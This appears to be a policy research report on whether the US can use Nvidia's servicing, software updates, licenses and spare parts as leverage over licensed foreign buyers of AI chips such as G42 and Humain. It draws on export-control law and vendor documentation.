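# Servicing, software updates and spare parts as leverage over foreign buyers of AI chips

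## Why servicing matters after the chips have shipped

Servicing leverage is influence over the owner of imported equipment that comes from being able to withdraw the updates, spare parts and technical support the equipment still depends on. Exporters of fighter jets and airliners have had it for decades. In AI policy, the equipment is advanced chips, most of them from the American company Nvidia. The United States lets some foreign buyers have these chips only on conditions, typically that restricted users in China get no access to them. Once the recipient (the foreign company or state body that owns or operates the chips) has them in its own building, the US government can no longer hold them back, but it may still be able to make Nvidia and its partners stop servicing them.

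### Clusters and the firms behind them

An AI cluster is built from GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Manufacturers mount several GPUs in a server along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and stack the servers in racks. Fast cables and switches connect the GPUs within each rack, and the racks to one another, so that thousands of GPUs can work on a single job. Nvidia's GB300 system, from its Blackwell generation, puts 72 GPUs in one rack. TrendForce, an analyst firm cited in The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*, estimates that each system draws about 140 kilowatts. At that rate, a 200-megawatt site could power roughly 1,400 racks containing 100,000 GPUs.

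Several companies support a cluster like this. Nvidia designs the GPUs and supplies their drivers (the software through which an operating system controls the GPU) and firmware (the low-level software that runs on the GPU or server board itself). Dell, Supermicro and other server makers build the machines and replace faulty ones under warranty. A local integrator often installs everything and takes the first call when something breaks. Clusters can also use other companies' chips. Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company, already has a cluster running on AMD's GPUs and processors with Cisco's networking, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. Withdrawing support from a cluster therefore usually requires more than one firm to stop, though the main suppliers in that example are American, as Nvidia is.

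### Export licenses and the gap they leave

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants licenses for AI chips under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. A license normally covers a particular item, quantity and end user, and BIS can attach conditions on where the chips must stay, who may use them and what the recipient has to report. The think tank CSIS, in *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, describes the arrangement as American computing power "with strings attached."

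Before shipment the government has a simple remedy. If BIS doubts the buyer, it refuses, and the chips stay where they are. Afterwards, a promise about who will be logging in next year is worth only as much as whatever BIS can still do to a recipient that breaks it. There are four main candidates:

- Denial of new chips: BIS refuses further export licenses for the recipient, or the vendor declines to sell.
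- A cut-off: Nvidia and its partners withdraw software, parts and support from chips the recipient has already installed.
- Penalties: US authorities fine, prosecute or blacklist the firms and people responsible, so far as they can reach them.
- Diplomatic pressure: Washington leans on the recipient's government, which usually wants other things from it as well.

It is easy to run denial of new chips together with a cut-off, and they work quite differently. Denial acts on what the recipient wants next, while a cut-off acts on what it already has. A company halfway through a building program has a lot to lose from denial. A company that has finished building, or has found another supplier, has much less to lose, and then a cut-off may be the only commercial hold left. Each delivery also shifts the balance a little, because it shrinks the outstanding order and adds to the stock of machines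 that somebody has to maintain. (Denial probably never runs out entirely, since most buyers will want the next generation of chips too.)

A vendor can also refuse to sell chips on its own initiative. Zawya's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown, FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia cut its list of Asian buyers by half in a crackdown on diversion to China. That decision affects future orders but does not by itself stop a dropped buyer from running a cluster it already has.

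### G42 and Humain

The clearest current case began on November 19, 2025, when the US government approved chip exports to two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department allowed each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That many chips would fill about 490 racks and draw about 68 megawatts at TrendForce's rate. A Reuters report carried by KFGO put their value at an estimated $1 billion.

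Humain and G42 both wanted far more chips than had been approved. Humain said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the approval covered under 6% of its stated plan. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that would hold about half a million GB300s, inside a campus meant to reach five gigawatts. G42's negotiator, Talal Al Kaissi, told Semafor that the campus would need "a lot more" chips (*Abu Dhabi's G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more*, 2025). At that point, the ability to deny new chips gave very strong leverage over both companies.

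The public knows little about the conditions. The Commerce Department called them "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. Two months later, the Middle East Institute's policy paper *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) still raised the idea of making them public.

Most of the available detail comes from G42, which has an interest in looking careful. In its statement on the approval, G42 (2025) wrote that a "Regulated Technology Environment," approved under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines, would govern the chips. G42 says elsewhere that this includes physical and logical access controls, personnel screening, and alignment with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalog of security controls. The company also plans to build location checks and cryptographic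 tracking of the chips into its data centers, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented." These sources describe a design, but they don't establish what the export license obliges G42 to do or what happens if it fails to comply.

Deliveries have been slow. The UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the first Nvidia shipment in May 2026, six months after the approval, and more were expected in the following months, according to SceneNow's *UAE Receives First Batch of US AI Chips as $1.4T Partnership Expands* (2026). The research group Epoch AI's directory entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed no operating capacity at the site in mid-November 2026. It projected 200 megawatts for December, but that projection deserves some caution because Epoch's latest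 satellite image dates from November 2025. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE. The Emirati government is now redrawing the campus as a network of smaller sites, some possibly underground, according to a Reuters report summarized in Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, which would give inspectors more places to visit.

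Humain seems to be at a similar stage with Nvidia's chips. In October 2026 it announced an expansion of about 27,000 GPUs, with its first deployments from the Blackwell Ultra line (which includes the GB300) planned for the fourth quarter (EconoTimes, *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA*, 2026). This suggests that few if any of its 35,000 authorized chips were running a year after the approval. BIS doesn't appear to have published any compliance findings about either company.

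On July 10, 2026, BIS issued a final rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), under which G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced chips without an export license. UAE government agencies got the same treatment, as did eight American companies operating there, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Other Emirati firms still have to apply for licenses. So does Humain, because the rule does not cover Saudi Arabia.

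BIS kept some hold on G42. The approval lapses automatically on April 6, 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise, and to stay approved the two firms must either become US companies by then or apply again. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026), reads "US companies" as companies headquartered in the United States. The approval also leaves in place the separate EAR restrictions on particular end uses and end users. If the approval lapses, G42 will again need permission for its next order of chips, but the chips already in its racks will keep running.

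At least until April, G42 no longer needs a new US government decision for each purchase. Applications used to give skeptics in the government a regular chance to object. A former Commerce Department official told Reuters that the new arrangement would leave no room for that debate (Freifeld 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The rule also seems to leave open what happens to the security and reporting conditions on any chips shipped under the 2025 approval. Because the US now has less leverage from refusing sales, it has to rely more on other kinds, and the threat of cutting off support won't provide much until G42 is running a large cluster.

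Vendors may become stricter even where the rules have loosened, though the evidence here is one analyst's guess about a company in upheaval. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down in November 2026. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, expects the company to honor its Gulf contracts but focus more on compliance and on checking how customers use the chips.

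### Whom a cut-off would hit

Threatening a cut-off makes the most sense against licensed buyers such as G42 and Humain, which the US government knows and has approved. If either company broke a condition, the government could in principle use every form of leverage listed above. The company would have support contracts to lose and, for some years at least, would want to buy more chips.

A holder of smuggled chips, by contrast, never accepted any conditions. The usual example is a data center in China that bought through middlemen. The law already denies it new chips, and it can't openly ask Nvidia for help with the ones it has. Because it is already largely cut off, threatening a cut-off changes little. The US government can hope instead that the lack of vendor support deters future buyers or makes the smuggled chips wear out sooner.

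Overseas cloud companies may have bought their chips lawfully, and they rent time on them to customers who could not import the chips themselves, so that only data crosses the border. The customer that worries Washington owns no equipment, so cutting off support would hurt the cloud company and all its other customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under the November 2026 rule, operators already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies must get an export license within 90 days or "face future export restrictions." That phrase more naturally means denying them new chips than cutting off support for the ones they have.

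One company can fall under more than one of these descriptions. Freifeld notes that export licenses for G42 were contentious partly because it might serve Chinese customers. The most likely way for G42 to break its conditions may therefore be to rent computing time to customers it isn't allowed to serve. Epoch AI thinks that G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and that OpenAI will use them. In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan would go to an unnamed American customer. A cut-off at either site could take computing power away from a US company as well as from the recipient that broke the rules.

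### Five tests of the threat

Whether the prospect of a cut-off can keep a recipient to its conditions depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Dependence: does the installed cluster need anything that only the vendor or its partners can supply?
2. Legal power: can the US government order those firms to withhold it, or can the firms withhold it under their own contracts?
3. Speed of loss: how much capacity would the cluster lose, and how soon? Newer chips overtake a GPU within a few years, so a decline slower than that is not much of a punishment.
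4. Substitutes: can the recipient get by with stockpiled parts, its own engineers, other suppliers or the gray market (trade in chips, parts and repairs outside the vendor's authorized channels)?
5. Willingness to act: would Washington really do it to a partner that hosts American forces and American cloud customers, and does the recipient believe that it would?

A bad answer to any one of these questions can make the threat ineffective. For instance, even if a cluster depended heavily on Nvidia's firmware, the threat would be empty if the recipient already had every version it was going to need. Good answers to all five would also be of little use if nobody noticed the breach, and detection at G42's sites may depend a good deal on monitoring that G42 runs itself.

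## List what an installed cluster still needs from its vendor

A working cluster will almost certainly still run the day after Nvidia stops supporting its owner. The drivers, firmware and libraries are stored on the owner's own disks and start without contacting Nvidia. The main exception is vGPU, a product for sharing GPUs between virtual machines, which slows computation almost to a halt without a valid software license. Otherwise, the owner loses future help, mostly security fixes, spare parts and engineers' advice. Those losses would take effect gradually and would affect some owners far more than others.

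### Drivers, firmware and CUDA

An AI program reaches the GPU through several layers of Nvidia software. It calls CUDA, a set of libraries for running general calculations on GPUs. CUDA passes the work to the driver, part of which runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The driver relies on firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor inside the GPU that handles start-up and management.

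Nvidia makes the drivers and firmware its GPUs need and provides most of them for free. Anyone can download drivers for data-center GPUs such as the H100 from Nvidia's public website. The GSP firmware comes in the same package, and according to Nvidia's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the installer puts it in a folder on the server's own disk, so the server can restart without a network connection. The cluster's operator can keep using the versions it has, but it can't write its own firmware because the GPU checks for Nvidia's cryptographic signature. Server makers supply additional firmware for their boards.

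A real case supports this. In a post on Nvidia's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a firm looking after GPU servers for a financial company asked whether it had to install a security fix from May 2026. The servers had no outside network connection, and the firm had no Nvidia support contract. Its inventory came to 11 Dell servers with 55 GPUs, including H100s, running five different driver versions. The firm reported no malfunction and asked only about security. (A fleet that small doesn't tell us how a training cluster of 10,000 GPUs would cope.)

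Nvidia maintains several branches of the driver at once. Under Nvidia's *Driver Lifecycle*, an ordinary production branch gets quarterly bug fixes and security updates for up to a year, and a long-term branch gets them for three years. Nvidia's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* gives these end dates:

- R535, long-term: June 2026
- R595, production: March 2027
- R580, long-term: June 2028

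A driver keeps working after its end date, but Nvidia stops fixing it. A recipient cut off now, in December 2026, would miss about four quarterly updates in the first year. By December 2029 all of these branches would have expired, and even a customer in good standing would have had to move to a newer one. But the drivers are on a public page, so closing a recipient's support account wouldn't be enough to keep new versions from it.

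The CUDA libraries follow the same pattern. Nvidia packages many of them in containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Customers need a key from Nvidia to download the AI Enterprise containers, each of which includes the CUDA libraries and the AI framework. If Nvidia revoked the key, the recipient would get no new containers but would still have the old ones. These go out of date quickly. According to Nvidia's *End of Life Branches*, the October 2025 production branch reached the end of its life nine months later, in July 2026.

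### What the open-source code replaces

Since 2022 Nvidia has published the source code of its driver's kernel modules, the part that runs inside Linux, under licenses that let anyone change and redistribute it. These open modules are the only ones Nvidia supports for Blackwell and later GPUs, including the GB300. If a new Linux release broke the driver, a recipient with good engineers could probably adapt the code themselves. They could also fix some security flaws, since several that Nvidia disclosed in 2026 were in the kernel layer.

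A recipient cut off from Nvidia could not replace CUDA or the GSP firmware, which both remain closed. When Nvidia announced the open kernel modules, it warned that all the parts must come from the same release, so an engineer can't combine this year's kernel code with last year's CUDA driver. The recipient could keep patching the last complete set it had received, but could not produce the next one.

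Volunteers maintain a separate open driver, Nouveau, which can load Nvidia's firmware but doesn't currently help with AI work. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, someone apparently on Nvidia's staff ruled out running the company's closed software on Nouveau for now and called Nvidia's help to the project modest.

### Software licenses that expire

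Cloud companies often divide a server into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer, and rent them to different customers. With vGPU, several virtual machines can share one GPU. Each needs a software license, which Nvidia enforces by technical means. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, a virtual machine that can't get a license when it starts runs at full speed for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a license but loses contact with the license server gets seven days by default. Performance recovers as soon as the machine gets a valid license. An older version for graphics work had a harsher penalty, with CUDA failing completely after 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for release 16.

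How fast Nvidia could cut off a recipient depends on who runs the license server. If Nvidia hosts it, a cut-off would affect running machines within about a week, and any machine that restarted in the meantime within 20 minutes of restarting. Many operators host the server themselves. Nvidia's user guide describes that kind of server as "fully disconnected" from the company's portal, with license files that last three years from download, so a cut-off could take almost three years to affect those operators' machines. Nvidia also sells licenses as local files for machines with no network connection.

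Many AI clusters will never encounter this check. Training a large model takes whole GPUs, so there is little reason to divide them. On a server without virtual machines, the driver runs ordinary CUDA programs with no paid license, according to Rafay, a company that sells software for managing GPU clusters. Rafay isn't a neutral source, but its account is consistent with Nvidia's documents, which describe software enforcement only for vGPU.

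Nvidia charges per GPU for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its broader package of AI software and support, through either a subscription or a perpetual license. Some GPUs, such as the H200 NVL, come with a five-year subscription, but buyers of Nvidia's own Blackwell servers have to pay for it separately. A customer whose subscription lapses loses the right to run the software, as well as new downloads, fixes and support.

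Nvidia can end a customer's right to use its software before the subscription lapses. Its license agreement for AI Enterprise, vGPU and networking software, last revised in May (Nvidia 2026), allows it to terminate with written notice if it reasonably judges this necessary to comply with the law. The customer must then stop using the software and destroy its copies. Termination also ends perpetual licenses, which otherwise continue after paid support expires. A customer might not comply, particularly a state-backed one that has already broken a promise to the US government. If it ignored the notice and didn't use vGPU, the software would probably keep running.

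### Network software, parts and engineers

Nvidia also sells much of the network that joins the GPUs and software for running it, including Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which operators use to monitor and configure the links. UFM needs patches, and *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Son, 2026) reports a batch from August 2026. After a cut-off, a network that is already configured should keep carrying traffic, but it would get harder to secure and perhaps to extend.

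The right to use networking software can also expire, since the license agreement provides for subscriptions charged per network adapter. The general agreement doesn't specify whether a program stops working when its subscription ends or keeps running unlicensed, so anyone relying on expiry as leverage would have to check each product.

Repairs depend on the server maker as well as Nvidia. Under Nvidia's *Enterprise Solution Support Terms and Conditions* (2025), Nvidia's engineers help a customer determine whether a GPU is faulty, but the customer has to get the replacement through the server maker. Nvidia replaces network equipment itself and sends the part by the next business day after it approves the return, if the customer has paid for that level of support. A cut-off would stop both kinds of replacement only if the server maker took part. The customer would then have to repair the cluster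 with parts from its own stock or other sellers. How much of the cluster it would lose after one year or three depends on failure rates and the size of that stock.

The vendor's engineers are easy to underrate because nothing breaks on the first day without them. When a large training job runs slowly, the cause could be a cable, a failing GPU, a driver bug or the customer's own code, and Nvidia's staff have seen many more such cases than any one operator has. Nvidia aims to respond within an hour when a fault has halted the customer's business and within two hours for other severe faults, though it doesn't promise a solution. I expect losing this help to hurt most in a cluster's first year and to matter less as local staff learn the system.

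Support is also fairly easy to restore, which makes it a better bargaining tool than something Nvidia could destroy but not restore. A customer that lets its contract lapse can rejoin, subject to availability, by paying for the gap plus any reinstatement fee. However, customers with support contracts also have to register where their equipment is and keep an accurate inventory, and Nvidia may audit it on site. Cutting off support would probably end most of that access, just when the US government had most reason to want it.

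### How unsupported software ages

An installed cluster ages fastest through security flaws. In May 2026 Nvidia fixed 14 flaws, the worst of which, CVE-2026-24187, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists data theft and system crashes among the possible results. A much larger batch followed on September 30. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws, including 98 in the GPU driver, of which 63 were high severity. The worst flaw, in the Linux software that manages vGPU, scored 9.9, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026). Nvidia's scheduled support for the R535 driver branch had ended three months earlier.

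How much an unpatched flaw matters depends on who can log in. An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-24187 only if they can already run programs on the machine. The risk is modest for an isolated cluster with trusted staff but serious for a company that rents machines to strangers, because any customer might be the attacker. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to research computing centers, therefore gave shared GPU systems top priority for the May fixes. The UAE's Cyber Security Council also told operators to update, in a notice published by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial free zone.

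Cutting off patches would put some pressure on G42 and Humain, because both plan to serve outside customers. An American cloud company would probably not keep its models on servers that had gone a year without patches. But a cut-off could also backfire, because an unpatched cluster is easier to break into, and the export conditions are meant partly to prevent break-ins.

Missing features take longer to matter. Developers keep releasing models with new designs, and they increasingly store numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. The GB300 can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but a new model needs well-tuned library code to run at full speed, and much of that code comes from Nvidia. A cluster that stopped getting updates would still run every model it ran before, but new ones might run slowly or need work by the recipient's own programmers. Programs built for a later version of CUDA may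 not run at all. For example, the R535 driver supports CUDA 12 but needs an extra compatibility package for CUDA 13.

Replacing a part can force a software change. Another GPU of the same model will usually work with the old driver, but a newer model may not. For example, a server still using Nvidia's closed kernel modules can't run a Blackwell GPU without changing them. Different versions on different servers can also be incompatible. Nvidia's list of known vGPU problems says that moving a virtual machine from a server on release 21.1 to one on release 21.0 fails. The financial company's mixed fleet suggests that separate servers can otherwise run different drivers, but a GB300 rack, whose GPUs work as a unit, probably allows less variety.

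### No kill switch

None of this lets Nvidia switch off a GPU. In August 2025, days after China's internet regulator began investigating whether Nvidia could remotely disable its H20 chips, the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in the Nvidia blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." Mujtaba's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* reports that Nvidia later repeated to reporters that neither it nor any remote actor could disable a GPU.

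Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to say this, because it wanted to sell chips in China. But its license agreement also supports the claim. In it, the company warrants that, to its knowledge, its paid software contains no "time bombs" or "disabling code" when the customer receives it. A cluster with no outside connection also couldn't receive a remote command. Reber distinguished hardware switches from optional software that the user controls. vGPU licensing belongs to the second category, since it can idle a virtual machine but can't disable the GPU underneath.

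So a cut-off can't interrupt a violation in progress. Suppose G42 rented 10,000 GPUs to a forbidden customer for a three-month training run. Even if the US government found out in the first week and Nvidia withdrew all support that day, the run would very likely finish, unless it depended on vGPU licenses from Nvidia's own server. The threat of a cut-off has to deter violations beforehand, by making the recipient worry about the state of its cluster one to three years later.

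The table ranks the dependencies by how much harm losing them would do within three years, with early harm counting for more. The ranking is for a cluster that rents computing time to outsiders. If only the operator's own staff used the cluster, security updates would rank much lower.

| Rank | Dependency and supplier | Connection or renewal | On the day it stops | After one year | After three years |
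|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vGPU licenses from Nvidia's cloud server | Regular connection | Restarted machines idle after 20 minutes, others after about a week | Idle until relicensed | Idle until relicensed |
| 2 | Replacement parts (server maker; Nvidia for networking) | Warranty or support contract | Recipient draws on its own spares | Capacity falls if spares run out | Possibly a large loss, depending on failure rates |
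| 3 | Driver security updates (Nvidia) | No connection; new release each quarter | No change | About four missed updates; outside customers may leave | All of today's main branches have expired |
| 4 | Engineers' diagnosis (Nvidia, server maker, integrator) | Paid contract | Hard faults take longer to fix | Worst for a new cluster | Local staff have partly caught up |
| 5 | Firmware updates (Nvidia, server maker) | No connection | No change | Unfixed flaws that the recipient can't repair itself | Newer parts may not match |
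| 6 | vGPU licenses from the recipient's own server | New license file every three years | No change | Usually no change | Licenses run out and machines idle |
| 7 | Network and rack software (Nvidia, server maker) | Subscription for some products | Probably no change | Unpatched flaws | Harder to extend or repair the network |
| 8 | New CUDA libraries (Nvidia) | No connection; key for some downloads | No change | Some new models run slowly | Some new programs don't run |
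| 9 | AI Enterprise subscription, without vGPU (Nvidia) | Periodic renewal | Right to use ends; software probably runs on | Old containers only | Old containers only |

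## Establish what can lawfully be withheld

US law would let the government stop most replacement GPUs and most of the software that Nvidia keeps behind a customer login. The government has much less power over anything Nvidia posts for public download, and it can stop ordinary technical advice only in some circumstances. Much depends on whether the recipient has broken a rule. If it has, and its suppliers know, some restrictions take effect automatically, without BIS having to impose them.

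### What counts as an export

In the EAR, "technology" means technical information, such as a repair procedure. A replacement GPU shipped from California to Abu Dhabi is an export. A GPU shipped from Taiwan is subject to the same rules, because BIS's foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to certain foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026. A Taiwanese server maker therefore can't avoid the EAR by shipping spare GPUs from its own factory.

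A firmware file can be an export too. BIS has long treated software as exported when a company sends it abroad or makes it available for download there, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not treat software as exported when foreigners only used it on an American server and received no code, software license key or controlled technology. In December 2024, BIS also clarified its controls on certain keys that let customers use software, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). A new vGPU software license file might therefore need BIS's permission, even though it contains no program.

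Advice is harder to classify, because the EAR regulate information rather than labor. An Nvidia engineer who emails a customer a controlled repair procedure has exported technology, but one who tells the customer over the phone to reseat a cable probably hasn't exported anything that BIS controls. US arms export rules cover assistance itself, as "defense services," but the EAR have no general equivalent. To stop all advice, BIS needs one of the broader prohibitions described below.

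Many exports also need no license. Anyone can usually ship fans, power supplies and ordinary cables to the Gulf without one, and BIS would have to restrict the recipient by name to stop those shipments.

### Replacement parts

A license exception is a standing permission to make certain exports without applying for a license. BIS has closed most of these exceptions for advanced chips going to a group of countries that includes China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. However, *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, keeps two that matter for servicing. License Exception RPL covers parts and repairs, and License Exception TSU covers some software and technical information. That text dates from July 2026, and the November rule has since amended the same part of the EAR, so anyone drafting a condition should check the latest version.

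Under the eCFR's *§ 740.10 License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, a supplier can send one-for-one replacement parts for the immediate repair of equipment that reached its owner lawfully. The regulation gives a printed circuit board with mounted components as an example of a part, which seems to fit a GPU module. The new part can't improve the machine, so a supplier can't replace a failed H100 with a GB300. The failed part must also be destroyed or returned to the supplier.

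Suppliers can't use RPL to build up a stock of spares abroad, but they can use it to replace parts the owner uses from a stock that BIS authorized with the original shipment. A recipient that wants an American-supplied reserve in case of a cut-off therefore has to ask for it early, and BIS can limit the amount.

A separate paragraph with tighter terms covers replacing a whole defective unit. The supplier can't use it to replace equipment that has worn out through normal use, so an owner couldn't rely on it to renew an aging cluster. In most countries, including the Gulf states, the replacement must also be free apart from transport and labor, which makes it roughly a warranty swap.

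So suppliers can normally keep sending parts, unless one of two clauses in § 740.10 applies. First, RPL is available only if nobody has violated the conditions of the original US authorization. If Humain broke a condition on its chips, its suppliers would automatically lose the exception for those chips, though a supplier that didn't know of the breach would probably keep sending parts. Second, BIS can write into the original authorization that later replacements need their own export license. BIS would then have to decide on every spare GPU, even if the recipient had followed all the rules. This second clause is the most useful part of the regulation for someone who wants servicing leverage, but BIS has to impose the license requirement before the chips ship.

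While G42's special approval lasts, spare GPUs should be as free of export licensing as new ones, so the company's suppliers hardly need RPL. If the approval lapses in April 2027, they could fall back on RPL for chips that G42 received lawfully.

### Bug fixes and repair instructions

License Exception TSU covers technology and software for operating equipment, and software updates that fix bugs, according to the eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)*. These updates must go to the original customer and can't add to what the software does. Nvidia's quarterly security patches seem to qualify, but a new CUDA library that lets old GPUs run new kinds of model probably doesn't and would need another legal route.

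TSU also covers repair instructions. A general note to the EAR's control list allows the "minimum necessary" technology for installing, operating, checking or repairing a product exported under a license or an exception. Nvidia could, for example, explain how to diagnose a failing GPU. The note excludes information about developing or producing the product.

Under § 740.2, BIS can suspend or revoke any license exception, in whole or in part and without notice, to protect national security or foreign policy. It could presumably revoke one for a single recipient. A milder step would be putting the recipient on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS couldn't confirm. No exporter can use a license exception in a deal with a listed party, so RPL and TSU would both end for that recipient. Listing might suit a recipient that refused an inspection but hadn't provably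 broken a condition.

Revoking an export license would not by itself stop repairs to chips already delivered. BIS can revoke a license without notice under its *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*, and it doesn't have to show a violation. When BIS widened this power, it explained in the notice of the change, *Export Administration Regulations*, that a foreign policy interest was enough. But revocation mainly affects chips that haven't arrived. It doesn't make an earlier, lawful delivery unlawful, so suppliers could still use the RPL exception to service the installed chips. A government that wanted to stop repairs would have to suspend the exceptions as well.

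### Software that anyone can download

An update ban would leave a large gap, because most published software is outside the EAR. Under § 734.7, software is "published" if its owner makes it available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example on an open website. When an update is outside the EAR, BIS has no export to license, so suspending TSU would make no difference.

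Nvidia's open-source kernel modules are the clearest case of published software, since anyone may copy and change them. The finished drivers, which include the GSP firmware, are also on a public page. They probably count as published too, but there are two arguments that they don't.

First, BIS could argue that software isn't available "without restrictions" if Nvidia's terms of use stop users from passing on copies, as they do for much of CUDA. The second argument concerns encryption. The EAR put stronger encryption software in a category called 5D002 and mass-market encryption software in 5D992. A finished program in 5D002 stays under the EAR even if it is published, unless its source code is public too, but a published program in 5D992 does not. Exporters normally classify their own products, so an export lawyer assessing an update ban would first want to know which category Nvidia has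 chosen for each driver and CUDA package.

The control list also has entries for software connected with advanced chips. Two of the main ones, 3D001 and 4D090, cover software for developing or producing the hardware, and a driver does neither. The encryption categories seem to fit drivers better, but they would apply to a public download only in the circumstances just described.

BIS has firmer authority over software behind a login. The AI Enterprise containers require a key from Nvidia, and vGPU requires a paid software license, so neither appears to count as published software. Nvidia could put future drivers in the same position by taking them off the public page and giving them only to approved customers. That would inconvenience every lawful user, and a recipient could use one leaked copy for months.

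### Servicing chips after a violation

General Prohibition Ten, in § 736.2(b)(10) of the EAR, bars anyone from selling, moving, financing, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR if they know that a violation has occurred in connection with it. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that a violation has occurred. A warning letter from BIS to Nvidia and Dell would probably give them that knowledge.

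This fills most of the gap on advice. If BIS told Nvidia that a particular cluster contained smuggled GPUs, an engineer who helped repair it could be breaking the law even if the help contained no controlled information. This may also partly fill the gap on public software. Nvidia could hardly send a known violator a driver and help install it, because that would be servicing the chip, whatever the legal status of the file. Leaving the same driver on a public page is different, because Nvidia wouldn't know who downloaded it.

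The prohibition also covers using the chips, not just servicing them, so an American tenant that knew of the breach could be at risk merely by continuing to run its models there. At Stargate UAE, that tenant would be OpenAI. BIS can authorize dealings that the prohibition would otherwise bar, and in such a case it would almost certainly have to. BIS can use the same power to restore servicing once a recipient has remedied the breach.

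### The November 2026 rule

Before November 2026, it was unclear whether renting computing time to a Chinese company could violate US export controls. BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed it in 2014. Wiley concludes that the controls therefore didn't bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries that couldn't import the chips.

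BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed that by adding § 744.24 to the EAR. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

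The rule uses "SI" (super intelligence) throughout where earlier rules used "AI." BIS made the change because of Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term doesn't refer to a more capable class of system.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates each GPU in a GB300 system at about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000:

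12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GPUs

That is fewer than three racks, or about 0.6% of the 35,000 chips in the 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain. Older chips count for less. In a January rule on sales to China, BIS (2026) rated Nvidia's H200 below 21,000, so it would take more than 570 H200s.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading customers over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers," which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the UAE breaks up the Stargate campus into smaller sites, those sites would probably count as linked. Sites that run separately apparently wouldn't, and the firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator might be able to keep several independent sites, each just under the limit.

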